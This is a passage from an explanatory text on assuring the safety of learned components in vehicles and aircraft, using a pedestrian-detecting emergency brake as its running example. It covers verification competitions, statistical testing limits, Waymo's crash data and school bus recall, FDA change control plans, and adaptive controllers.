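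The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. It encloses the output of each unit between straight lines, which quickly gives cautious limits on the network's output. If these limits do not show whether the property holds, the tool splits the problem into cases and examines many of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

The original ACAS Xu runs took between seconds and days per problem, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

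The overall figure of 94% gives too favourable a picture of how well these tools handle image recognition. Almost a third of the regular problems concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable values). A deliberately simple tool, which its developer entered as a baseline, solved 46% of the regular problems. The best results on individual sets vary widely:

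| Problems | Parameters | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 100% of 62 |
| Small image classifiers with short time limits | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 84% of 180 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
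| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 63% of 60 |

A problem can count as "solved" because a tool found a counterexample rather than a proof. For the small image classifiers, the best tools found five times as many counterexamples as proofs, so the 84% mostly reflects how easily those networks fail. The organisers and other contributors also selected many problems for their difficulty. For the classifiers that recognise 100 kinds of object, for example, they removed problems that a basic method could already prove. The percentages therefore do not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary photograph.

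The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for only 18 problems. The difficulty of verification also depends on both the network's size and how much the property lets the input vary. A small network can be hard to verify over a wide region, and a large one may be easy if only a single pixel can change.

The last row of the table covers networks trained specifically to resist small changes. For each network, Ladner and colleagues report how often it is right on ordinary test images and how often a verifier can also prove that no permitted change would alter its answer. One network for recognising ten kinds of object was right for 83.5% of the images, and the verifier found a proof for 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255 (still only about 3% of the range),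 was right for 57.2%, with a proof for 35.5%.

Verifiers can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results, or claimed violations without a valid counterexample, for the fourth-placed tool and one for the winner. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A clean result in one competition does not show that a verifier is free of errors. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

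### From pixels to pedestrians

The competition includes one problem set that resembles the pedestrian detector. Its network is a simplified version of the object detector YOLOv2 and takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels. An image from a one-megapixel camera has about 370 times as many pixels. The verifier starts with an image of an object and considers every change to the pixels within a set limit. The property holds if, after every such change, at least one of the network's predicted bounding boxes still identifies the same object with sufficient confidence.

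A proof of this kind is worth more than a single test because it covers all the images in a small region around the original, while a test guarantees nothing about even a slightly different image. Such a proof could show that a little camera noise won't make the network miss a child it had detected.

But the region is small compared with the differences between real photographs. Suppose a child in a dark coat stands in front of a white wall and moves sideways by one pixel. The pixels along the edge of the coat may change from nearly black to nearly white, far more than the 8/255 in the example above. A person would hardly notice, but the new image lies outside the proven region. Proving the property for 10,000 photographs would still not guarantee it for the next one.

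Some researchers try to describe changes in the scene instead of changes in the pixels. One set of competition problems covers movements of an indoor camera, but its examples are a shift of 0.01 millimetres and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Closing the door of a parked car may move its camera more than that.

Another set of problems tests a property closer to the one required for the brake. A generator network draws a road image with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Engineers can specify this property because the distance is now an input, as it was for ACAS Xu. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

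The proofs apply to images that the generator can draw. These images are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and their appearance depends only on the distance and four other numbers. To apply such a proof to a real road, engineers would have to show that the generator can draw everything a camera might capture there. For that, they would need a complete description of the possible scenes, which is the specification they lacked for the detector.

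Formal verification is more useful for components that have a complete specification, such as a network that reproduces a table of stopping distances. It can also check partial requirements, for instance that a detector never reports a pedestrian taller than 2.7 metres. To test whether the detector finds a child 13 metres away, the team still has to collect photographs of children at that distance and count how many it misses.

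## How much can test statistics show?

Suppose the team photographs 300 different children standing 13 metres from the car, and the detector finds every one. This may have been luck, because a detector that misses one child in 200 would still find all 300 more than a fifth of the time. The team therefore needs to know the highest miss rate at which a perfect result would still be plausible.

### From a clean test to a failure rate

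Let *p* be the probability that the detector misses a child. Assume that the photographs are independent of one another and represent the children the car will meet. The detector finds one child with probability 1 − *p*, so it finds *n* children in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%:

- (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
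- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

After 300 photographs without a miss, the team can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 3/300, or 1%. A detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of missing none of them. This is different from a 95% chance that this particular detector is good enough, which also depends on what the team knew beforehand. The limit rises to about 4.7/*n* with one miss in *n* photographs and 7.8/*n* with three.

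The same rule works for hours or miles of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish a failure rate over time from a probability of failure on demand. The second suits equipment that acts only in an emergency. The brake needs both measures. Failing to brake matters only when someone is in the way, so testers can stage those emergencies and count them. The brake could also engage without cause at any moment, so for that failure testers have to count hours or miles of ordinary driving.

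### One failure in a billion hours

For civil airliners, the most often quoted limit on catastrophic failures is one per billion hours. By the rule above, a test would have to run for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one computer, or more than 340 years on a thousand computers running side by side.

The limit formally excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable when engineers treat every other risk numerically. They also cite a calculation that makes the limit seem less extreme. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

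Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), looked for ways to shorten the test. One was a reliability growth model, which uses the failures that testers have found and repaired to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. They fitted such a model to six experimental programs and extended the trend to the required rate. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

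Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs. A program that handles one input a month and needs a tenth of a second for each could finish its tests in 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and the pedestrian detector receives 20 images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine a test result with what an observer believed before the test. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Giving it the same chance of running for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

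A stronger starting belief would shorten the test, but it needs justification, and the developer's record is an obvious place to look. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one will be sufficiently reliable, leaving about 8% doubt. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long clean test improves confidence somewhat, but nowhere near enough.

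Neither paper claims that extremely reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people knew this only because many switches had been in use for a long time. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options, either to accept a less demanding requirement or to stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, but states elsewhere that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

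Statistics are more useful for the pedestrian detector than for conventional flight software because the detector fails much more often. A few thousand independent encounters are enough to measure a 2% miss rate quite well. Statistics are again less useful when the manufacturer wants to claim that the whole car almost never kills anyone.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US traffic. In 2013, that rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show this with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

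Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet that has had some deaths needs far more miles to establish its rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which the same 100 cars would need about 400 years to drive.

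"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers could not prove autonomous cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015.

### What a driverless fleet has recorded

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with a benchmark based on police reports for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

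| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The unrounded percentages imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the upper limit on the rate is 7.8 ÷ 271.3, or about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. That is about a seventh of the benchmark, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

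The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not establish how the fleet's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Their figure applies only if nobody has died, and it uses a national death rate that includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, about 51 million miles per quarter, the fleet would take 43 years to cover 8.8 billion miles.

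Outside researchers have confirmed part of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute of US car insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than theirs.

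Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to the comparison with average drivers. They argue that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted people, so the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims partly addresses the point about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, though the drivers of those newer cars could still be distracted or drunk.

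In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list, the safety researcher Phil Koopman raises a different objection, that average failure rates miss concentrations of risk, such as negligent driving in particular situations or harm that shifts from one group to another. Waymo's figures do not suggest that harm has shifted to pedestrians overall, with about 7 pedestrian injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 93. But they do not show whether these crashes involve mostly children, or mostly one kind of crossing.

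The record also reflects the performance of the whole system, including expensive sensors and staff who provide remote guidance. It is good evidence that a car containing learned components can be safer than human drivers on certain streets, but it doesn't give the miss rate of any individual detector in the car.

### Old miles and new software

Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of its service so far, and researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems similarly in studies of emergency braking systems. But a passenger today rides with the current release, which has driven only some of those miles.

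Waymo's totals through March 2026 come to about 220.6 million miles, which leaves 50.7 million for the following three months. If every car had received a new release on 1 April and nobody had died since, the rule would give an upper bound of 5.9 deaths per 100 million miles for that release, more than five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

For serious crashes, the recent miles are more informative. The rounded totals imply few or none in those three months, while human drivers would have had roughly eight. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, though, so late reports could raise the count.

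Pooling can hide a bad release. If one release had serious crashes as often as human drivers do, and Waymo withdrew it after 5 million miles, it would probably have caused about one serious crash. The pooled rate would rise from three crashes to four over 271 million miles and would still be 93% below the benchmark.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that earlier miles cannot simply carry over after a repair, because the repair may introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. To be confident that the repaired program is even as reliable as the old one, engineers need either a long period of failure-free running or some other reason to believe that the repair did no harm. Waymo similarly uses the crash record to check its past judgements, but relies on a separate safety case, with tests of each new release, to decide whether the release may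 go on the road.

### Five misses in a row

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but errors tend to persist from one camera image to the next, as in the lane-keeping case study. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in single images, and a miss is dangerous only if the detector misses the same person five times in a row. The probability of five misses is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million, if the misses are independent, but 5% if whatever hides the person in the first image also hides them in the next four.

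At 20 images a second, the first and fifth images are only a fifth of a second apart, so the true figure is probably much nearer 5%.

For example, suppose one pedestrian in 20 wears dark clothes at dusk, and the detector misses these pedestrians in 90% of images and everyone else in about 0.5%. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the probability of five misses in a row is 0.05 × 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%, nearly 100,000 times the figure for independent misses.

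Littlewood and Strigini give a similar reason why separately written programs tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one program makes it more likely that the others will fail on the same input.

For such programs, the error can stay hidden for a long time. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, testers could run the versions for 100 years and probably never see two fail together.

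The team developing the detector is in a better position, because runs of misses are common enough to count. It should treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one trial and record whether the detector found the person in time. A set of 10,000 images that shows 100 people then provides only about 100 trials. If the detector finds everyone in time, the test limits the miss rate to 3%, not the 0.03% that would follow from counting each image as a trial. Even the 3% limit is optimistic if all 100 people walked past on the same sunny afternoon.

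### When the test set is unlike the road

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in service. The National Academies describe three causes: the training data may leave out part of the operational design domain, they may come from a simulator that differs from the real world, or cases rare in training may become common. They give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital that treats mostly military veterans or people from rural areas.

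A test result can become misleading when the mix of conditions changes, even if the test included every kind of image. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set with 10% night images, it misses 1.9%. In a northern city in December, where 60% of its encounters might be in the dark, it misses 6.4%. Waymo's record is limited in the same way, since its five areas have no appreciable snow. A novelty detector can warn of some shifts, but it also makes mistakes.

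Separate results for each condition would reveal the problem, but it is hard to collect enough data on rare cases. After 30 encounters with wheelchair users and no misses, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 10%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1% in each of the 360 combinations of distance, weather, light and type of person, the team needs 300 encounters without a miss in every combination, or 108,000 in all. As the number of combinations grows, more of them will also pass by chance. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% in all 360, about 18 would still get through their 300 encounters without a miss.

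Label errors cause trouble in testing as well as in training. Annotators are most likely to overlook pedestrians who are hard to see, and the detector probably has trouble with the same ones. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom the annotators overlooked 50. The detector misses 100 of the labelled pedestrians and 40 of the 50 unlabelled ones. The team reports a miss rate of 1.0%, although the true rate is 1.4%. A test cannot establish a miss rate much lower than the error rate of its labels.

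A test set also becomes less informative as developers reuse it. A detector that misses 1% of children has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-photograph test with no misses. If the developers try 20 such detectors, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. They would naturally keep a detector that passed, but its result would be little evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of children.

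The same thing happens more slowly when a team adjusts one network after each test and tries again on the same images. Even without cheating or looking at the images, the developers learn from the scores which changes suit that set. The remedy is for a separate team to keep a set of images from the developers and use it only once, to test the final version. If that version fails, the next attempt needs new images.

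### Guarantees from learning theory

A generalisation bound is a theorem which typically states, with 95% confidence, that a network's error rate on new images is at most its error rate on the training images plus a margin. Developers would like such a guarantee because it would not depend on a particular test set.

In one of the simplest bounds, the margin is √((ln *M* + 3) ÷ (2*n*)), where *n* is the number of images and *M* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. The margin grows with *M* because, as with trying 20 detectors, having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them fits the images by luck.

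A fairly small neural network with a million weights, each stored as 32 binary digits, has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible versions, so ln *M* is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, or 330 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

A sealed test set gives a much smaller margin with far less data, because the team has already chosen the network and *M* is therefore 1. With 10,000 independent images, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Mathematicians have found tighter bounds for training, for instance by using the fact that many trained networks can be compressed to a fraction of their size. For large networks, these bounds still tend to be much higher than the error rates that testers measure.

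EASA, the European aviation regulator, managed a two-year project that examined such guarantees. The project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), was funded by the European Union and published its final report in 2024. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's guidance on learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence that errors in data and training have been found and corrected. They used aviation examples to assess methods and tools for establishing whether data are representative, what guarantees of generalisation are possible, and how robust models and learning algorithms are.

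The second area depends on the first, because the usual bounds assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in service. Even a bound tight enough to be useful would not apply to a detector trained on summer images and used in winter.

### Simulation and sampled scenarios

Most driving contains no emergency, so most test miles reveal little about the brake. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of a car once in 100,000 miles, and the system fails in one such encounter in 1,000. That is one failure in 100 million miles. Testers who simulate only these encounters need 3,000 runs without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, while on the road they would need 300 million miles.

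Testers can also simulate difficult cases more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If 2,000 simulated encounters by day produce 2 failures and 2,000 at night produce 40, the failure rates are 0.1% and 2%. If 10% of real encounters happen at night, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. For the northern city, where 60% happen at night, it is 1.24%, which the testers can calculate without repeating any runs.

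The saving depends on knowing how often each scenario occurs, which the team has to learn by observing real roads. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the team believed, failures per mile double. The calculation also leaves out every scenario nobody thought of. Simulation cannot reduce the risk from those scenarios, and only driving real miles can put a statistical limit on it, where the 3/*n* rule applies again.

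Simulated images add the problem of sim-to-real shift, in which a detector may find every computer-drawn child and miss real ones, or the reverse. This matters much less for the programmed decision rule, since its inputs are a few numbers and engineers have good physical models of how a car brakes. A sensible approach is to measure the detector's misses on recordings of real encounters, including how long each run of misses lasts, and feed those patterns into a simulation of the rule and the car. Simulating each miss independently at random would repeat the mistake of multiplying 5% by itself five times.

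Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to measure their rate of fatal crashes, so the company has used simulation to study them. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not very surprising, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal conflicts. The study also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it contains few situations that people find easy, and a learned component may fail in some of those.

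## What if the component is retrained or learns in service?

If a team finds that its pedestrian detector misses too many children, it will usually collect more images and retrain the detector. The old test results then come from a version the cars no longer use. Engineers have a method for deciding how much of the checking to repeat when ordinary software changes.

### Following a change through the code

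Change impact analysis is a search for everything a proposed change could affect. If the manufacturer wants to raise the brake's limit from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds, for example, an analyst starts at the software requirement that contains the number and follows the trace links down to the unit that decides whether to brake, and from there to its tests. She also looks for other code that reads the same value, such as a unit that sounds a warning shortly before the car brakes. Then she follows the links up to the hazards. Earlier braking helps a pedestrian who has not seen the car, but it also makes the car brake for people who were about to step back.

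The analysis shows which of the old evidence is still valid. At a distance of 13 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds, so the correct result for a test at those values changes from no braking to braking. The team rewrites that test, adds others near 14 metres, and repeats the track tests. The unit that cleans up the sensor readings never uses the limit, so its earlier results remain valid. Before relying on them, the analyst checks for less obvious connections between units, such as shared memory or a change that makes one unit run longer and delays another past its 50-millisecond deadline.

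ISO 26262 and DO-178C both call for a change impact analysis when developers modify software they have already checked. This works because code that a change cannot reach will still give the same output for the same input.

### One more batch of images

Suppose the team adds 2,000 images of children in pushchairs to the training data and retrains the detector. The training algorithm adjusts nearly every weight, and no weight traces to a particular requirement. The analyst has to assume that any output may have changed, so the team must repeat all the detector's tests.

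The programmed units around the detector are less affected, but some of their old results may no longer hold either. If engineers chose the rule of three detections in a row to suit the old detector's false alarms, they need to check that it also suits the new detector's.

Earlier approval of a network does not automatically carry over when the computer that runs it or the development environment changes, even if the weights stay the same. European aviation guidance requires an impact analysis whenever either changes, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

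Repeating the tests is not enough if the team looks only at the average. Here is how an old and a new detector might compare on the same 10,000 pedestrians:

| | New detector finds | New detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found | 9,730 | 70 |
| Old detector missed | 120 | 80 |

The miss rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, but 70 of the new detector's 150 misses are people whom the old one found. If many of those 70 use wheelchairs, the update has made the car more dangerous for wheelchair users.

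*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "negative flip" for an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and measures these flips in networks that classify photographs. In one comparison, replacing a network with a larger one reduced the error rate from about 30% to about 25%. Yet about 4% of all the test images went from right to wrong, which would be 2,000 new mistakes in a test set of 50,000. If the two networks' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 70% of 25%, or more than 17%, so the networks mostly failed on the same images.

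The researchers reduced negative flips by penalising the new network during training when its outputs differed from the old network's, with a heavier penalty on images the old network had classified correctly. They also found that using a group of networks as the reference reduced negative flips further without making the new model less accurate.

Later work found the same problem in other kinds of model. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff and colleagues, 2024) studied language models adapted to particular tasks. When the underlying model changed from Llama 1 to Llama 2, some correct answers became wrong, and the researchers' training method removed up to 40% of these cases. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni and colleagues, 2024) found that an updated network may also be fooled by a deliberately altered image that the old one handled correctly.

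These experiments show that a higher average score is not enough to justify approving a new detector, although they did not involve emergency brakes and the size of the effect will vary by task. Developers can compare the old and new versions image by image and refuse to release the new one if it adds misses in the most dangerous scenarios. They can also run the new version in cars without connecting it to the brakes and examine the cases where the two versions' outputs differ.

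To compare versions image by image, the team must reuse the same images for every version, so it still needs a separate sealed set to estimate how often the final version fails.

### Approving changes in advance

A regulator that reviews a product once must decide how to handle later versions. Reviewing each one from the beginning would be slow, and manufacturers might keep a worse version in use to avoid the delay. If the regulator accepted updates without review, the original approval would be applied to a product that differs from the one it reviewed.

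The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without asking again. An early case was Caption Guidance, authorised in 2020, which helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. In December 2024, the FDA issued its final guidance for software that uses AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*.

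A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of several changes together.

A program that marks possible tumours on scans from two makes of scanner might have a plan that allows the manufacturer to retrain it for a third make. The protocol would state how many new scans the test needs, who labels them, and what share of tumours the program must find. It should set that target separately for each make, because the retrained program might do well on the third make and worse on the first two. If the update fails the test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change in the program's purpose, such as diagnosing a different disease,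 would fall outside the plan and normally need a new review.

The FDA thus approves a procedure and a set of limits before the final software exists. This is stricter than approving a procedure alone, because every update must meet a measurable target. But if a plan allows each version to find 1% fewer tumours than the one before, five updates could each pass and leave the program finding about 5% fewer than the original. Comparing every update with the originally approved version, or with a fixed minimum, prevents these losses from adding up.

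Most AI devices that the FDA authorises still have no such plan. The guidance allows both manual and automatic updates, and versions can differ between hospitals. Automatic and local updates are harder to justify because the manufacturer has to show in advance that the tests will catch a bad update at every site. The approach suits manufacturers that know which changes they will want, but it helps little when an unforeseen fault needs urgent repair.

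### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop and wait. Waymo explained this behavior in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

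The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

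The filing does not state whether Waymo had retrained a network or changed the prediction method in some other way. In either case, the faulty behaviour came from a part that had not changed. An analyst could follow trace links from the predictor to every function that uses its output, including this feature. To know that the feature needed testing beside a stopped school bus, she would also need to know when the new predictions would differ from the old ones.

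| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on, in the first case Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs it in all affected cars |
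| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin that is picking up children |
| 25 March | Another does so in Austin |
| 9 November | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo tested the correction before installing it. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now behaved better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said it was updating the software. Installation continued until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have received the correction yet, which makes the incidents weaker evidence against it.

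Austin ISD wrote to Waymo on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving while children were travelling and whether it had a suitable correction (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

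The incident on 12 January is the most informative because the NTSB has published an account of it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car then drove past while the stop arms were still out.

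This error differed from the fault Waymo had described in its recall. The correction may have worked as intended, so that the car no longer moved merely to get out of the bus's way but still passed the bus for another reason. Testing the corrected feature would not have revealed the error, because it came from the remote employee. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers do not set a very high standard on that street.

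The NTSB added the 25 March incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). In November, NHTSA opened its inquiry into 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the correction (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The Austin figures alone do not show this, since the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November and had issued only 25 tickets in all by 9 March (The Texas Tribune, 2026). NHTSA must be counting incidents from other places, or ones that did not lead to a ticket.

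Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Austin had roughly 20 weeks of school from April to early November. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, we would expect about 30 in that time, so chance cannot explain their absence. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 weeks without a violation put the upper limit on the rate at about one in seven weeks. Both calculations assume that the police ticketed violations as consistently as before and that Waymo's cars met as many school buses. The data also cannot separate the effect of the November correction from that of later changes.

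When a fault is frequent, we can find out fairly quickly whether a correction has had any effect. At 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two weeks without a violation is only about 5% if nothing has changed. Showing that the rate is below one violation per school year takes about three school years without a violation. Waymo would probably have released many new versions by then.

A count of violations also needs a denominator. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus. It also asked for every relevant software change since March 2020, the versions before and after each change, and the tests and measures Waymo had used. With this information, NHTSA can calculate the violation rate per encounter for each release and see whether a drop in violations followed a correction or only a change in where the cars were driving.

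The fault described in the recall caused no collisions. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, thinks the recall did not fully solve the problem. The January incident supports that view if the problem is cars passing school buses. It does not show that Waymo failed to repair the specific fault named in the recall, which is much narrower and is what a conventional regression test would have checked.

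### When every car has its own version

Engineers can test a retrained network before they install it, and can put the old one back if it goes wrong. A component that learns in operation keeps changing after installation, so the tests apply only to the version that left the factory. After some months on the road, the component in every car may differ from that version.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls fixed components "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will cover only fixed models. The draft aviation standard for machine learning also excludes online learning. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA expects additional oversight for learning systems, with monitoring during operation and continued evaluation of safety. It finds that practical guidance for this stage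 is still vague or left to developers and operators.

A periodically retrained component therefore counts as "learned", however often it is retrained, provided that each version is tested and then stays fixed. A detector that the manufacturer retrains every week is easier to assess than one that adjusts itself slightly on every journey.

A pedestrian detector that learned while driving would also need a way to identify its errors, but no one labels the images in a moving car. If the detector used its own outputs as labels, an image of a child it had missed would be labelled as an empty road. A network that trains for months on motorway journeys can lose some of its ability to handle city streets, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

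Adaptive control is more manageable, because the component often adjusts only a few numbers. The brake controller, for example, might change its time limit to match the grip of its brakes. For a vehicle travelling at speed *v* and slowing at rate *a* to stop safely, the time to collision must be at least *v*/(2*a*) seconds when braking starts. At 10 metres per second and 8 metres per second squared, that is 0.625 seconds, so a limit of 1.2 seconds includes a margin of 0.575. If the same software goes into the loaded van, which slows at only 4 metres per second squared, the controller can measure this and raise the limit to 1.25 + 0.575, or about 1.8 seconds, correcting the mistake the van's engineers made when they reused the software.

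But a faulty sensor could make the van appear to slow at 16 metres per second squared when it brakes. The limit would drop to about 0.9 seconds, and the van would start braking 9 metres from a pedestrian when it needs 12.5 metres to stop.

Engineers can prevent the worst of this by keeping the limit between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds whatever the controller learns, and they can test both ends of that range before the vehicle leaves the factory. At 1.2 seconds, any vehicle that slows at 4.2 metres per second squared or more will still stop in time at this speed. The van cannot brake that hard, so its safety depends on the controller choosing the right value within the range, and restricting the range does not show that it will.

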